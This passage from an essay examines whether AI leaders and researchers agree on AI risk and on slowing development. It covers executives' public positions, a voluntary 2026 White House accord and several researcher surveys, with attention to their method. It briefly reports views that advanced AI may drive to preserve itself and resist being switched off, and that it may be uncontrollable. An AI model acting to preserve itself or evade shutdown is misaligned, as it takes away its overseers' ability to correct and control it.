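| 1, 1, 2, 4, 4, 4, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 4 | 70% | 30% | No |
| 1, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 5, 5 | 4 | 90% | 70% | Yes |
| 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 4.5 | 100% | 0% | No |

The middle row counts as a consensus even though one leader disagrees strongly, so the rule is less strict than Tucker's unanimity. In the last row, everyone agrees with the sentence, but the group splits evenly between 4 and 5, so nobody is on the median and the row does not count as a consensus. The rule tests whether people agree on the degree as well as the direction, which makes it too strict for the simple question of who supports a slowdown.

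Saeri and colleagues used the rule only for ratings of who is vulnerable to AI's risks and who is responsible for dealing with them. For the severity of harm, each expert spread 100 percentage points across five levels, from negligible to catastrophic, and the researchers reported averages without declaring a consensus. That was sensible, because the experts disagreed most about the probability of catastrophe. An average of 10% could mean that everyone said 10%, or that half said 20% and half said zero.

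### Where 13 leaders stand

The table below shows whether 13 AI leaders supported each of the four claims as of December 2026, based on each leader's most recent relevant statement. "Partly" means the leader supports the claim with an important condition. "No clear statement" means the leader's public statements don't make their position clear.

| Leader | Risk claim | Act-now claim | Rules claim | Slow-down claim | Main statement |
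|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Nov 2026 |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Partly: required standards, no law specified | Yes | Nov 2026 |
| Elon Musk, xAI | Yes | Yes | No clear statement | Yes | Sept 2026 |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | No clear statement | Yes | Sept 2026 |
| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | Yes, mainly through concentrated power | Partly: each company for itself | No | No | Sept 2026 |
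| Jensen Huang, Nvidia | No clear statement | Partly: companies should stop unsafe products | No | No | Dec 2026 |
| Satya Nadella, Microsoft | No clear statement | Partly: supports outside auditors | No clear statement | Partly: if a few companies don't control it | Sept 2026 |
| Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft AI | Yes | Yes | No clear statement | No clear statement | Sept 2026 |
| Sundar Pichai, Google | No clear statement | No clear statement | No clear statement | No clear statement | Feb 2025 |
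| Yann LeCun, AMI Labs | No | No | No clear statement | No | Oct 2026 |
| Eric Xu, Huawei | No clear statement | No clear statement | No clear statement | No | Sept 2026 |
| Zhang Peng, Z.ai | Yes | Yes | Partly: a ban on superintelligence | Partly: a ban on superintelligence | Oct 2025 |
| Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek | No clear statement | No clear statement | No clear statement | No clear statement | None |

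Some of these entries are judgment calls. Altman's views on regulation have changed more than once. According to the Future of Life Institute, he urged the US Senate in 2023 to adopt federal licensing and outside audits, then told Congress in 2025 that requiring government approval would be "disastrous" for American leadership in AI. The standards he proposed in November 2026 are closer to his earlier position. Musk called for regulatory oversight in 2014 but now prefers that competitors review one another's models. According to TimesLIVE, Hassabis said that Amodei's essay "points towards the right path forwards" but that the details needed work. His statement supports a slowdown more clearly than it supports any particular law.

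Nadella fits neither camp. Huang and Isaac report that in a post on 13 September he backed outside auditors and wider work on ways to make such proposals "more than just talk", but also wanted to "accelerate and spread the benefits of AI". These aims are compatible if the benefits come from wider use of existing models, but Nadella did not say whether he wanted the most advanced models to improve more slowly.

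His colleague Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, is more worried about control. He said that controlling something more capable than all of humanity would be a far greater challenge than any people have faced, and that controlling an AI that believes it may be conscious "may well be impossible". He wants developers to remove all speculation about consciousness from the documents they use to train AI. This would guard against a danger that has not yet appeared, so it supports the act-now claim. He was also criticizing a competitor, Anthropic, for the way it trains Claude.

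The Future of Life Institute found that the heads of Google DeepMind regularly talk about extreme risks in interviews, while the leaders of Google itself do not. Pichai's remark that the biggest risk could be missing out is nearly two years old and was about opportunity, so it is weak evidence of his view on any of the four claims.

The heads of Chinese AI companies vary just as much. Zhang Peng of Z.ai signed the October 2025 statement that called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, which goes further than Amodei does. Xu wants Chinese firms to keep building more powerful models. Liang rarely speaks in public, and Beijing has told DeepSeek not to talk to the media without approval, so his silence is weak evidence of what he believes. Tucker's condition about coercion matters here because a government that can keep an executive quiet may also influence what he says when he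 does speak.

Counting the entries gives four quite different results:

| Claim | Yes | Partly | No | No clear statement | Highest possible support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 7 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 92% |
| Act-now | 6 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 92% |
| Rules | 1 | 2 | 2 | 8 | 85% |
| Slow-down | 4 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 69% |

The last column assumes that everyone who is silent or partly in favour fully supports the claim. Even then, fewer than 90% would support the slow-down claim or the rules claim, so these leaders do not have a consensus on either. They could still have a consensus on the risk claim and the act-now claim, but only if enough of the silent or partly supportive leaders declared full support. The highest possible support for the risk claim falls to 85% if Huang's scorn for "doomsday narratives" counts as a denial.

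The Delphi rule gives an even clearer result on slowing down. If "no" counts as 1, "partly" as 3 and "yes" as 5, the median for the ten leaders with a stated view is 3. Only Nadella and Zhang are within a point of it. An average would place the industry in a moderate position that eight of the ten do not hold.

The choice of leaders affects the result as much as the choice of claim. Amodei, Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Zuckerberg lead or help direct the main American frontier developers. All five accept the risk claim, and four want a slowdown. A journalist who spoke only to them could reasonably report broad agreement. Replacing Hassabis with Pichai, who is also a leader at Google, reduces clear support for a slowdown to three of five. Among all 13 leaders, four clearly support one (31%).

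Adding people from one company can shift the count the other way. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and its co-founders Jared Kaplan and Chris Olah all signed the 2023 extinction statement. Including them would raise clear support for the risk claim from seven of 13 to ten of 16, or from 54% to 63%, without adding another company. Counting one person per company would measure agreement across the industry more fairly, but it would require choosing between Nadella and Suleyman, whose public positions differ.

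### The White House Accord as a test

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Leaders of some of these companies had spent the month arguing about whether to slow down. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, and Trump said he would appoint someone to oversee it (Associated Press, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

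The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit. A company that broke its promise might suffer bad publicity, but it would face no penalty under the accord.

A useful test of a joint text is whether anyone had to change his mind to sign it, and nobody obviously did here. Amodei, Altman and Zuckerberg already supported outside evaluators, and Huang could accept voluntary controls and still say that the industry needs no new laws. The accord supports part of the act-now claim, since companies would put controls in place before a catastrophe. It doesn't commit them to the slow-down claim, and it doesn't meet the rules claim because it is voluntary.

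Signing also required little of a company, since it could largely interpret the commitments for itself, and refusing would have risked annoying the president. An executive who thought AI harmless might well have signed just to avoid that risk, so a signature is weak evidence of what an executive believes about the danger.

The accord does reflect some real agreement between the camps, though. Amodei, Altman, Zuckerberg and Nadella all want someone outside the company to check its safety work, and Huang supports "rigorous evaluation" of models. They disagree about who should do the checking, what the checkers may see and whether the law should require it. A survey that asked leaders only whether they favour independent evaluation might find near-consensus, but it would be a mistake to report this as support for slowing down.

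### Whether researchers could build one

AI researchers mostly lack the kind of organised process that climate scientists use to work out what they agree on. In *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, Bommasani (2025) argues that the leading AI research conference should provide one. He says that researchers produce plenty of evidence and that the International AI Safety Report, led by Bengio, summarises it well, but that there is no established process for turning evidence into agreement. Because NeurIPS drew more than 16,000 people in 2024 and has a strong scientific reputation, he thinks it could include enough researchers to be legitimate and persuade policymakers to take the results seriously.

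His model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which the United Nations set up in 1988. Governments and organisations nominate experts, and a bureau selects authors with a balance of regions and disciplines. The authors reach agreement by argument instead of voting. When they can't agree, they report their uncertainty in standard terms tied to stated probabilities, and they may describe rival interpretations. Governments go through the summary for policymakers line by line, but the scientists can veto changes that misrepresent the science. This procedure addresses Beatty's worry, because dissenting authors can put their disagreement on record.

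Bommasani suggests starting with inexpensive trials. NeurIPS could set up a working group that meets throughout the year, invite papers that try to resolve conflicting evidence, and hold debates with surveys before and after to see whether anyone changed their mind. The topics he proposes are fairly technical, such as which tests of a model are trustworthy, or which measure should decide whether a law applies to it. President Biden's 2023 executive order used computing power as the measure, requiring developers to report safety tests for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Some researchers defend such thresholds, while others think computing power is a poor guide to risk.

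The most serious objection is that AI researchers are too divided to reach a consensus. Bommasani concedes that the disagreement is immense: some experts expect AI to replace all human labour by 2027, while others regard it as an important but normal technology. He replies that climate scientists also disagreed vehemently before the IPCC brought them together. He adds that people who disagree about the largest questions can still agree on better measurements or on a procedure for reducing their uncertainty. For example, experts on open models largely accept that the right question is how much risk a model adds beyond what people could already do, though they disagree about the answer.

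This reply works well for measurement but less well for the risk claim. Climate scientists could check their forecasts against each year's temperatures, but a forecast of an AI catastrophe may be impossible to check until it is too late. Bommasani himself notes the criticism that the IPCC's search for agreement leads it to favour expected outcomes over extreme ones. AI experts disagree most about extreme risks, so a similar process could produce a sound report that leaves out what the public most wants to know. The IPCC also publishes a full assessment only about every five years, which is slow for a technology whose developers talk about dangers in the next 6–12 months.

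NeurIPS would also have difficulty being independent of the AI industry, which pays for much of the conference, sends many of its attendees and is represented in its leadership. Bommasani thinks the conference can manage this with conflict-of-interest rules like those it uses for reviewing papers. Those rules may stop a reviewer from judging a colleague's work, but they don't help much when a large part of the field has the same kind of employer. By Miller's standard, a NeurIPS consensus would be more convincing if university researchers, counted separately, reached the same conclusion.

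The lack of an accepted process already affects policy proposals. The 2025 statement on superintelligence proposes a ban that could not end without "broad scientific consensus", so someone would have to decide when scientists had reached one. Under Vickers's 95% threshold, the ban might last for decades, while under a simple majority it could end with nearly half of the experts still opposed.

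## What surveys of AI researchers show

AI researchers have no equivalent of the IPCC, so surveys are the closest substitute. They can show whether other specialists share the concerns of company heads, though not what the company heads themselves think. Unlike open letters, surveys also record disagreement.

### More safety research, but no agreement on pace

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run the longest series of surveys of AI researchers. In 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, it questioned people who had published at leading AI conferences. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the latest round. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the project emailed invitations to 19,874 addresses in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. It received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%, and analysed 1,580 of them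 after removing people it had invited by mistake. The newest answers therefore predate the Hugging Face breach by about a year and a half.

Three of the questions bear directly on whether to deal with AI's dangers now or later: how valuable it is to work on the alignment problem today, whether safety research deserves more priority, and what pace of progress respondents would like.

The question about alignment starts from Stuart Russell's argument about why highly advanced AI might be dangerous. In the 2016 survey, published as *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), most respondents thought Russell had identified a problem of at least moderate importance. Most also thought that working on it at the time was less valuable than working on other problems in AI, which is close to the view Andrew Ng expressed in 2015. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that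 by 2023, slightly more than half considered the problem very important or among the most important in the field, but respondents still did not generally think that working on it then was more valuable than other work. This doesn't necessarily mean they favored waiting, because someone who thinks alignment is as valuable to work on as other problems may still want people to start now.

Support for safety research has grown. In AI Impacts' 2016 survey, 47% of respondents wanted AI safety to have more priority. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a separate survey of machine learning researchers, put the figure at 68%, though its description of safety included making systems "more robust" and "more trustworthy", which hardly anyone opposes. In AI Impacts' latest round, 72% wanted more or much more safety research. A large majority of these researchers, though not nearly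 all, therefore accept at least part of the act-now claim.

They were much more divided about speed. AI Impacts asked respondents which pace of global AI development over the next five years would make them most optimistic. In 2023, about 35% chose a slower pace, 27% the current pace and 35% a faster one, according to The Decoder's *A survey of 2,778 researchers shows how fragmented the AI science community*. The 2024 figures were almost the same, at 34%, 29% and 34%, though support for a "much slower" pace rose from 5% to 9%.

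The 72% measures support for more safety research, not for a slowdown. In 2024, 63% preferred the current pace of development or a faster one. If the same people answered both questions, at least 35% of researchers wanted more safety research without slower development.

### The chance of extinction

In 2023, AI Impacts invited about 20,000 researchers who had published in six conferences and journals to take a survey, and 2,778 (15%) took part. One version of a question about extinction risk asked how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 respondents to that version gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean was much higher because a minority gave very large probabilities.

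In the 2024 round, the median was 10% and the mean was 18.3%. The table also shows when respondents thought there would be a 50% chance of *high-level machine intelligence*, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people.

| Year of survey | Respondents | Response rate | Median chance of extinction or similar | Even chance of high-level machine intelligence by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
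| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 5% (for "extremely bad" outcomes) | 2061 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 5% | 2059 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 5% | 2047 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 10% | 2042 |

In 2016, researchers expected high-level machine intelligence in 45 years, and by 2024 they expected it in 18. Their opinion of the danger may have changed less than the doubling of the median from 5% to 10% suggests. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median can jump that far when a few people near the middle change their minds. Across all the wordings in 2024, 51% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%, so the median only just reached that figure. The mean rose by about two percentage points.

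The probabilities also cover more than extinction. Grace acknowledges in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that it isn't clear how much of the risk respondents assign to extinction and how much to a severe loss of human power. Some respondents wrote in their comments about disasters other than extinction.

Researchers can expect AI to be good for humanity and still accept the risk claim. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 68% of respondents thought high-level machine intelligence was more likely to turn out well than badly, but nearly half of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome.

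### What researchers name without a prompt

In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) at University College London asked a more open question and got very different results. They sampled people who had posted AI papers to an online archive between January 2020 and February 2024, emailed 99,516 of them in the summer of 2024, and analysed 4,260 responses. Their reported response rate of 7.6% counts every survey started, while the responses they analysed were 4.3% of the invitations. About 77% of the respondents worked in universities or research organisations.

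The survey team asked respondents, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" They sorted 3,718 written answers into categories by hand, allowing up to three per answer. Existential risk came up in 3.4%, or about 126. The most common worries were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%).

No single worry dominated, so existential risk was closer to the top of the list than its 3.4% might suggest. The ranking also depends on the team's categories, which separated existential risk from alignment and control (4.0%), the development of superintelligent or sentient systems (2.0%), unspecified fears about safety (1.6%) and disempowerment (1.0%). Together, these five categories come to at most 12.0%, which would put them ahead of malicious use. But one could merge other categories too, and O'Donovan and colleagues found that nearly a quarter of answers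 mentioned some form of misuse, overuse or uncritical use. However the answers are grouped, most researchers' main worry was something other than people losing control of AI.

Ananya Karanam, who did most of the sorting, writes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the 3% figure for existential risk "doesn't tell the full story", because a larger group worried about controlling or aligning future systems. The share who named existential risk was about the same in universities and companies.

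The same researchers could give both this survey's answers and AI Impacts', because the questions differ. AI Impacts asks everyone to estimate the probability of one danger, and about half gave at least a 10% chance to a catastrophe on the scale of extinction. Respondents to the London survey named only their main worry, and 3% chose existential risk.

Suppose 100 researchers all think there is a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe and a 95% chance that AI will spread false information in the next election. Their median answer to AI Impacts' question would be 10%. But all 100 might name false information as their main worry, in which case none would put existential risk first when answering the London question.

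The 2024 AI Impacts survey suggests that something like this happens. It asked respondents how concerned people should be about various scenarios over the next 30 years. Portfolio reports that 83% thought the spread of false information, such as deepfakes, deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 77% said the same of large-scale manipulation of public opinion. The figure for a powerful AI with badly set goals was lower, at 46%, even though critics accuse the survey of exaggerating the risk of extinction.

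This explanation is incomplete, though. Someone who really expected a one-in-ten chance of human extinction would presumably worry about it more than about deepfakes. Perhaps many researchers think the danger is decades away or that they can do nothing about it. Others may have answered 10% because a survey asked for a number, though the belief has little effect on their lives. If so, their answers are weak evidence of what they would do about the danger.

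People's expectations of AI also affect what they fear. In the London survey, 51% agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI) was inevitable. The survey didn't define AGI, which usually means AI that can match people across most intellectual tasks. Among those who agreed, 5% named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who did not. Hype was the main worry for 2% of those who agreed and 10% of the others. LeCun's doubts about today's systems fit this pattern.

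The London respondents were mostly positive about AI. About 87% thought its benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, and 9% thought the risks were greater. Researchers who are positive about AI can still be concerned about it. O'Donovan and colleagues describe a survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Bao, Calice and Brossard, who found that 41% saw both high risks and high benefits, compared with 21% of the public.

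### How much the wording matters

A *framing effect* is a change in answers caused by how a question is asked. AI Impacts found a very large one in its forecasts. In 2024 respondents gave 2042 as the date by which machines had an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people. When the question was about machines taking over every occupation, the date was 2098. Occupations are made up of tasks, so it is hard to see why the second should take 56 years longer, and Grace and her co-authors are not sure either.

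The extinction answers varied less. In 2023 every version of the question had a median of 5% or 10%. The version with the 10% median asked only about catastrophes caused by "human inability to control future advanced AI systems", while the general question about AI catastrophes had a median of 5%. The narrower outcome can't be more likely than the general one. Different people answered the two versions, so no one necessarily gave contradictory answers, but the narrower question's wording seems to have made the danger easier to imagine.

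Karger and colleagues (2023) found a far stronger effect when they gave people examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and asked for the chance of extinction in the form "1 in X". The answers were almost a million times lower than those to the usual question. AI Impacts replies that researchers have seen this effect only once, and that someone who meant a tiny fraction of a percent would more naturally write 0% or 1% than 5%. This is a convincing answer to the charge that people wrote the wrong number by mistake, but it is less convincing if they had no settled number in mind.

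Critics of the AI Impacts surveys think the questions push people towards alarm. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* makes this argument, and Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, has also criticised the survey's framing. The London team adds that AI Impacts treats AI researchers as if their expertise let them predict the future. The team thinks that asking for a probability hides how uncertain researchers are and leaves no room for risks the questions do not mention. It also points out that AI Impacts focuses on existential risk.

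In reply, Grace points out that half of the 2023 respondents rated everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before extinction was mentioned even as an example. She also tested the questions on volunteers who thought aloud as they answered. More broadly, she argues that governments have to guess about the future whether they hurry a technology or regulate it. The survey also disproved the common claim that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction.

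That last argument is Grace's best, and it holds even if the probabilities are inaccurate. Anyone who says AI experts dismiss the danger has to explain why half of them gave it a 10% chance. But the argument doesn't justify treating 10% as a measurement of the risk, and AI Impacts itself advises readers to treat such forecasts as rough estimates.

The London survey's framing also affects its results. The team asked researchers for "one thing", so a danger that everyone ranked second would not appear. The team calls its 3% figure a corrective to the focus on long-term risks, but the answers can't show that researchers consider their other worries unimportant. Both teams also had opinions on the subject. AI Impacts takes the risk of extinction seriously, while O'Donovan and colleagues interpret their results as support for the idea that AI is a "normal" technology.

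### Who answers

*Nonresponse bias* arises when the people who answer a survey hold different views from those who do not. Only 4% to 21% of the people invited to the AI Impacts and London surveys took part, so this bias could affect all of these surveys.

Estimates of extinction risk from AI can vary widely depending on who is surveyed. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a study at Harvard University, surveyed the audience at a public event using a version of AI Impacts' extinction question. Before the event, the median answer was in the 40–60% range and the mean was 50.5%. The researchers in AI Impacts' 2023 survey had given a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%.

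The audience had chosen to come, and according to the study, this self-selection is a likely reason for the gap. The audience also was not a sample of AI researchers, was asked a question that included the word "unimpeded", chose from ranges instead of writing a number, and answered more than two years later. The passage of time probably explains only part of the gap, since the mean among AI Impacts' respondents rose by just two points in the year after 2023. A headline that presented this audience's answers as the views of "people who follow AI" would have been alarming but poorly supported.

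To guard against this problem, AI Impacts writes to each author individually and says only that the survey is about "the future of AI progress". It also sends reminders, and in 2023 it offered people about $50 to take part. About 95% of those who answered at least one question that year finished the survey, so few people quit when they reached the questions about extinction.

Respondents who had thought "very little" or "a little" about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%. This is the most persuasive check for bias from people joining the survey because they feared AI, since these respondents are unlikely to have done so. Only about one respondent in ten described the subject as a particular interest.

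These checks don't rule out the possibility that some sceptics ignored the invitation because they recognised AI Impacts and dislike its work. Grace knows of a few such people. In 2024 the project gave people who declined a way to explain why, and two of the 12 who gave a reason mentioned objections like this. Twelve people out of many thousands are far too few to show how common the attitude is.

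In a forum discussion, *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, one reader proposed inviting a random sample of about 4,000 researchers and paying each $100, which might persuade more to answer. Paul Christiano, the former OpenAI researcher, asked in reply how large the bias from nonresponse might be.

In the 2024 survey, 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or something similar. If researchers who hold this view were *k* times as likely to answer as those who do not, and *r* is their share among respondents, then their share among everyone invited is *r*/[*k* − (*k* − 1)*r*].

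| How much likelier worried researchers were to answer | Share of all invited researchers who would give at least 10% |
|---|---|
| Equally likely | 51% |
| 1.5 times | 41% |
| Twice | 34% |
| 3 times | 26% |

A moderate nonresponse bias would turn the slim majority into a minority, so the figure of "half" is unreliable, but the minority would still be large. To bring it down to 3.4%, the share who named existential risk in the London survey, worried researchers would have to be about 30 times as likely to answer as other researchers. Nonresponse bias is therefore a poor explanation of the gap between the two surveys, and the difference between their questions explains it much better.

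The London survey is at least as exposed to this bias. O'Donovan and colleagues assume there was some self-selection, and Grace criticises them for not reporting any effort to reduce or measure it. She also notes that they excluded 20% of the completed surveys because the respondents had not clicked "yes" on a consent form. This is a normal ethical rule, but it further reduced an already small share of the invited researchers.

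Neither survey provides much evidence about the views of the people who build the most capable models. AI Impacts thinks researchers at frontier developers are probably under-represented in its survey, because those companies now publish less at the conferences where it finds respondents. If employees who see unreleased models have become more or less worried than university researchers, these surveys largely wouldn't show the difference.

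### Does unfamiliarity explain a lack of concern?

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey of 111 people. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe.) Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at the NeurIPS conference, and about 10% took part. Roughly two thirds of the participants were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers, most of whom came from a fellowship programme in Cambridge.

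Field found two clusters of opinion. People in one see AI as a tool that its users can control. They tend to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always switch off a misbehaving AI, and that others overstate the catastrophic risks. People in the other see advanced AI as an agent that people may be unable to control, and they expect it to develop a drive to preserve itself.

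The clusters don't correspond neatly to "later" and "now". Field's survey defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. In the survey, 42% agreed that AGI was "too far away to be worth worrying about", but 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, so at least 19% must have agreed with both statements. Those respondents may have been thinking of catastrophes that don't require AGI, such as an attack by people using a less capable system.

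Many AI researchers share LeCun's technical doubts. Only 27% of Field's respondents agreed that existing machine learning methods could produce AGI. In a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, summarised by O'Donovan and colleagues, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to do so. Both surveys predate the models of 2026. Unlike LeCun, though, many researchers with these doubts still see cause for concern. The percentages in Field's survey imply that at least half of his respondents did not agree that existing methods could produce AGI but thought researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

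Field explains the clusters mainly by respondents' familiarity with AI safety research. He asked how well they knew terms such as *instrumental convergence*, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. About 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. Those who knew the term better were less likely to think that people overstate catastrophic risks. The difference was larger for *scalable oversight*, ways of supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Among respondents who knew this term well or fairly well, 15% agreed that people can always turn off an AI that misbehaves, compared with 41% of the others.

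Field concludes that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with AI safety research. If he is right, teaching researchers about AI safety should make them more concerned. In a related experiment within his survey, respondents rated the same statements before and after one of four short readings, assigned at random. Three were warnings about technology, including an excerpt by Russell, and the fourth was an ordinary news article about AI that did not mention existential risk. Respondents' concern rose slightly after reading, but not by enough to rule out chance.

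The experiment was a weak test, since people can't learn a field from a reading of less than five minutes, and only 87 people continued past it. Still, it did not support the causal explanation, and there are other good reasons to doubt that explanation. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the view that risks are overstated was only 0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in people's answers. The cause could also run the other way, because people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about its dangers.

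The safety researchers also make the correlation harder to interpret. They knew the terms and were very worried. Their average agreement with the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated was 1.6 out of 5, compared with 3.3 among academics. People presumably become safety researchers because they are worried, and a group of about ten can noticeably affect a correlation in a sample of 111.

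Field's data would support the opposite explanation about equally well. The most concerned respondents were slightly less familiar with ordinary machine learning concepts, so a sceptic could claim that they were afraid because they didn't know enough engineering. A correlation can't establish either claim. A stronger test would be to teach a randomly chosen group of researchers about AI safety for several weeks, then compare their views some months later with those of similar researchers who weren't taught.

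### A poll from October 2026

The news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers online between 1 and 9 October 2026, weeks after Amodei's call for a slowdown. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that almost 40% thought development of the most advanced systems should slow down. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), which appears to cover the same poll, reports that more than half wanted to slow or stop that development.

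The poll also asked about recursive self-improvement. About 26% thought AI systems could already do it, and another 21% expected it within two years. About 30% found it very plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, 33% found it somewhat plausible, and 8% found it not at all plausible. Yet 48.5% expected AI's long-term effect on humanity to be good, and 29% expected it to be bad. As in the larger surveys, many respondents who saw a serious danger were hopeful overall.

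The Cybernews poll had 103 respondents, too few to measure opinion precisely. Even if Cybernews had chosen them at random from all AI researchers, a result of 40% would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points. That margin doesn't include any bias in who chose to answer an online poll from a news site. The entry requirements were also loose, since a researcher could qualify by contributing to a paper that had not yet been peer reviewed.

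The Cybernews result is hard to compare with AI Impacts' survey of December 2024, in which 34% preferred a slower pace. Cybernews asked whether development should slow down, while AI Impacts asked which pace would make people most optimistic, and the two projects found their respondents in different ways. The incidents of 2026 may have changed researchers' minds, but a new AI Impacts survey with the same wording would be a much better test of that than comparing these two surveys.

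## What surveys of executives and governance specialists show

Researchers' opinions can't be taken as those of the people who run AI companies. No known survey has asked a defined sample of frontier developers' heads about caution, so the claim about "most AI leaders" rests on their public statements. In July 2026, for example, Axios wrote that America's AI architects were "converging on a chilling consensus" that progress might soon have to slow down, citing the employees' letter and remarks by Altman. The letter and remarks show that some prominent people hold this view, but not what share of AI leaders do.

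Collections of quotations have the same weakness, because a company's apparent position can depend on whom the journalist quotes. In the October 2026 Reuters round-up, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, says that new AI safety laws are urgently needed. He wants independent evaluators, an emergency brake and a legal duty to report incidents. Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, has not clearly endorsed a law.

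Surveying the heads of AI companies would be easy because there are so few of them. Candid answers would be harder to get, because with only a dozen respondents, readers could often guess who said what.

Two projects question the companies or their staff, but on other subjects. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) grades companies' safety practices, partly using a questionnaire. More than half of the companies answered it, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) shows the kind of question it asks, such as whether a company has a whistleblowing policy for staff who work on frontier AI and whether outsiders can read it. A company can have a good policy regardless of what its chief executive believes about catastrophe.

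The other project is an anonymous survey by AIWI, a nonprofit that campaigns for protections for AI employees. Anyone who works at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic or Meta may take part. The survey covers raising concerns at work and what stops people from speaking up, but not how fast AI should advance. AIWI plans to publish a report.

### Near-unanimity on safety practices in 2023

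The nearest substitute is a survey that is more than three years old. In *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023), Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues asked specialists what companies trying to build AGI should do. They invited 92 people in April and May 2023, and 51 (55.4%) replied. Twenty-five respondents worked for AI developers, a category that included OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta. Most of the others worked in universities, think tanks or nonprofits.

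The researchers, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, first chose organisations and then people within them to invite. They judged expertise by publications and job roles, and also considered who was likely to be available and willing. They acknowledge that this probably favoured people they already knew. The response rate was much higher than in the surveys of AI researchers, but the respondents came from a small professional circle, so the results provide little evidence about the industry as a whole.

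Respondents rated 50 practices on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). On average, 85.2% of respondents supported each practice. Several practices had 98% support, including risk assessments before a model's release, tests for dangerous capabilities, third-party audits, and red teaming, in which people attack a model to find its weaknesses. Only one practice, notifying other developers before releasing a powerful model, lacked majority support.

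Even if all 41 people who didn't reply had opposed audits, about 54% of those invited would still have supported them. The team's summary, *New Survey*, reported a "broad expert consensus" on many of the practices, and for the most popular ones that is a fair description of what the people invited thought.

It is less clear how well the result represents the wider field. Schuett and colleagues took many of the practices from what developers were already doing or planning, so some respondents were endorsing their own employers' practices or plans. The statements were also abstract. The researchers suspect that this raised agreement, but they call it "a feature, not a bug" because they wanted a starting point for more detailed standards.

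### What developers' staff said

Staff at AI developers rated the practices most favourably, with an average of 1.54 across all of them, compared with 1.36 in civil society and 1.16 in academia. Schuett and colleagues suggest that people closer to the technology support the practices more. Another explanation is that the survey sought out specialists in AI safety and governance, so the developers' respondents probably included many people whose job is carrying out such practices. Engineers who train models, or chief executives who have to pay for the delays, might have answered differently.

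On a few practices, developers' staff differed from the rest in interesting ways:

| Practice | All respondents | Developers' staff | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause development if a model shows dangerous capabilities | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| Avoid releasing a model much more capable than any existing one | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Notify a suitable government body before release | 0.9 | 0.5 | Academia 1.5, civil society 1.0 |
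| Let other developers scrutinise a model | 0.7 | 1.2 | Academia 0.3, civil society 0.2 |

Staff at AI developers seem to have preferred scrutiny by their peers to government involvement, which is roughly Musk's position in 2026. But the groups were small, and the differences on individual practices could all be due to chance.

The first two practices in the table come closest to the slow-down claim, but neither is equivalent to it. Under the first, a company pauses when it finds a dangerous capability but can run at full speed until then. Huang, who opposes a coordinated slowdown, gives companies much the same advice. The second would prevent sudden jumps in the capability of released models, but a developer could comply by releasing many small improvements in quick succession. It drew the most disagreement of any practice on the list, at 16.2%.

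Agreement on practices therefore does little to settle how fast AI should be developed. Schuett and colleagues noted in 2023 that it was still unclear what developers should do after finding a dangerous capability, and whether a coordinated pause was feasible. AI leaders were still arguing about this in autumn 2026.

### The Delphi study's view of the risk

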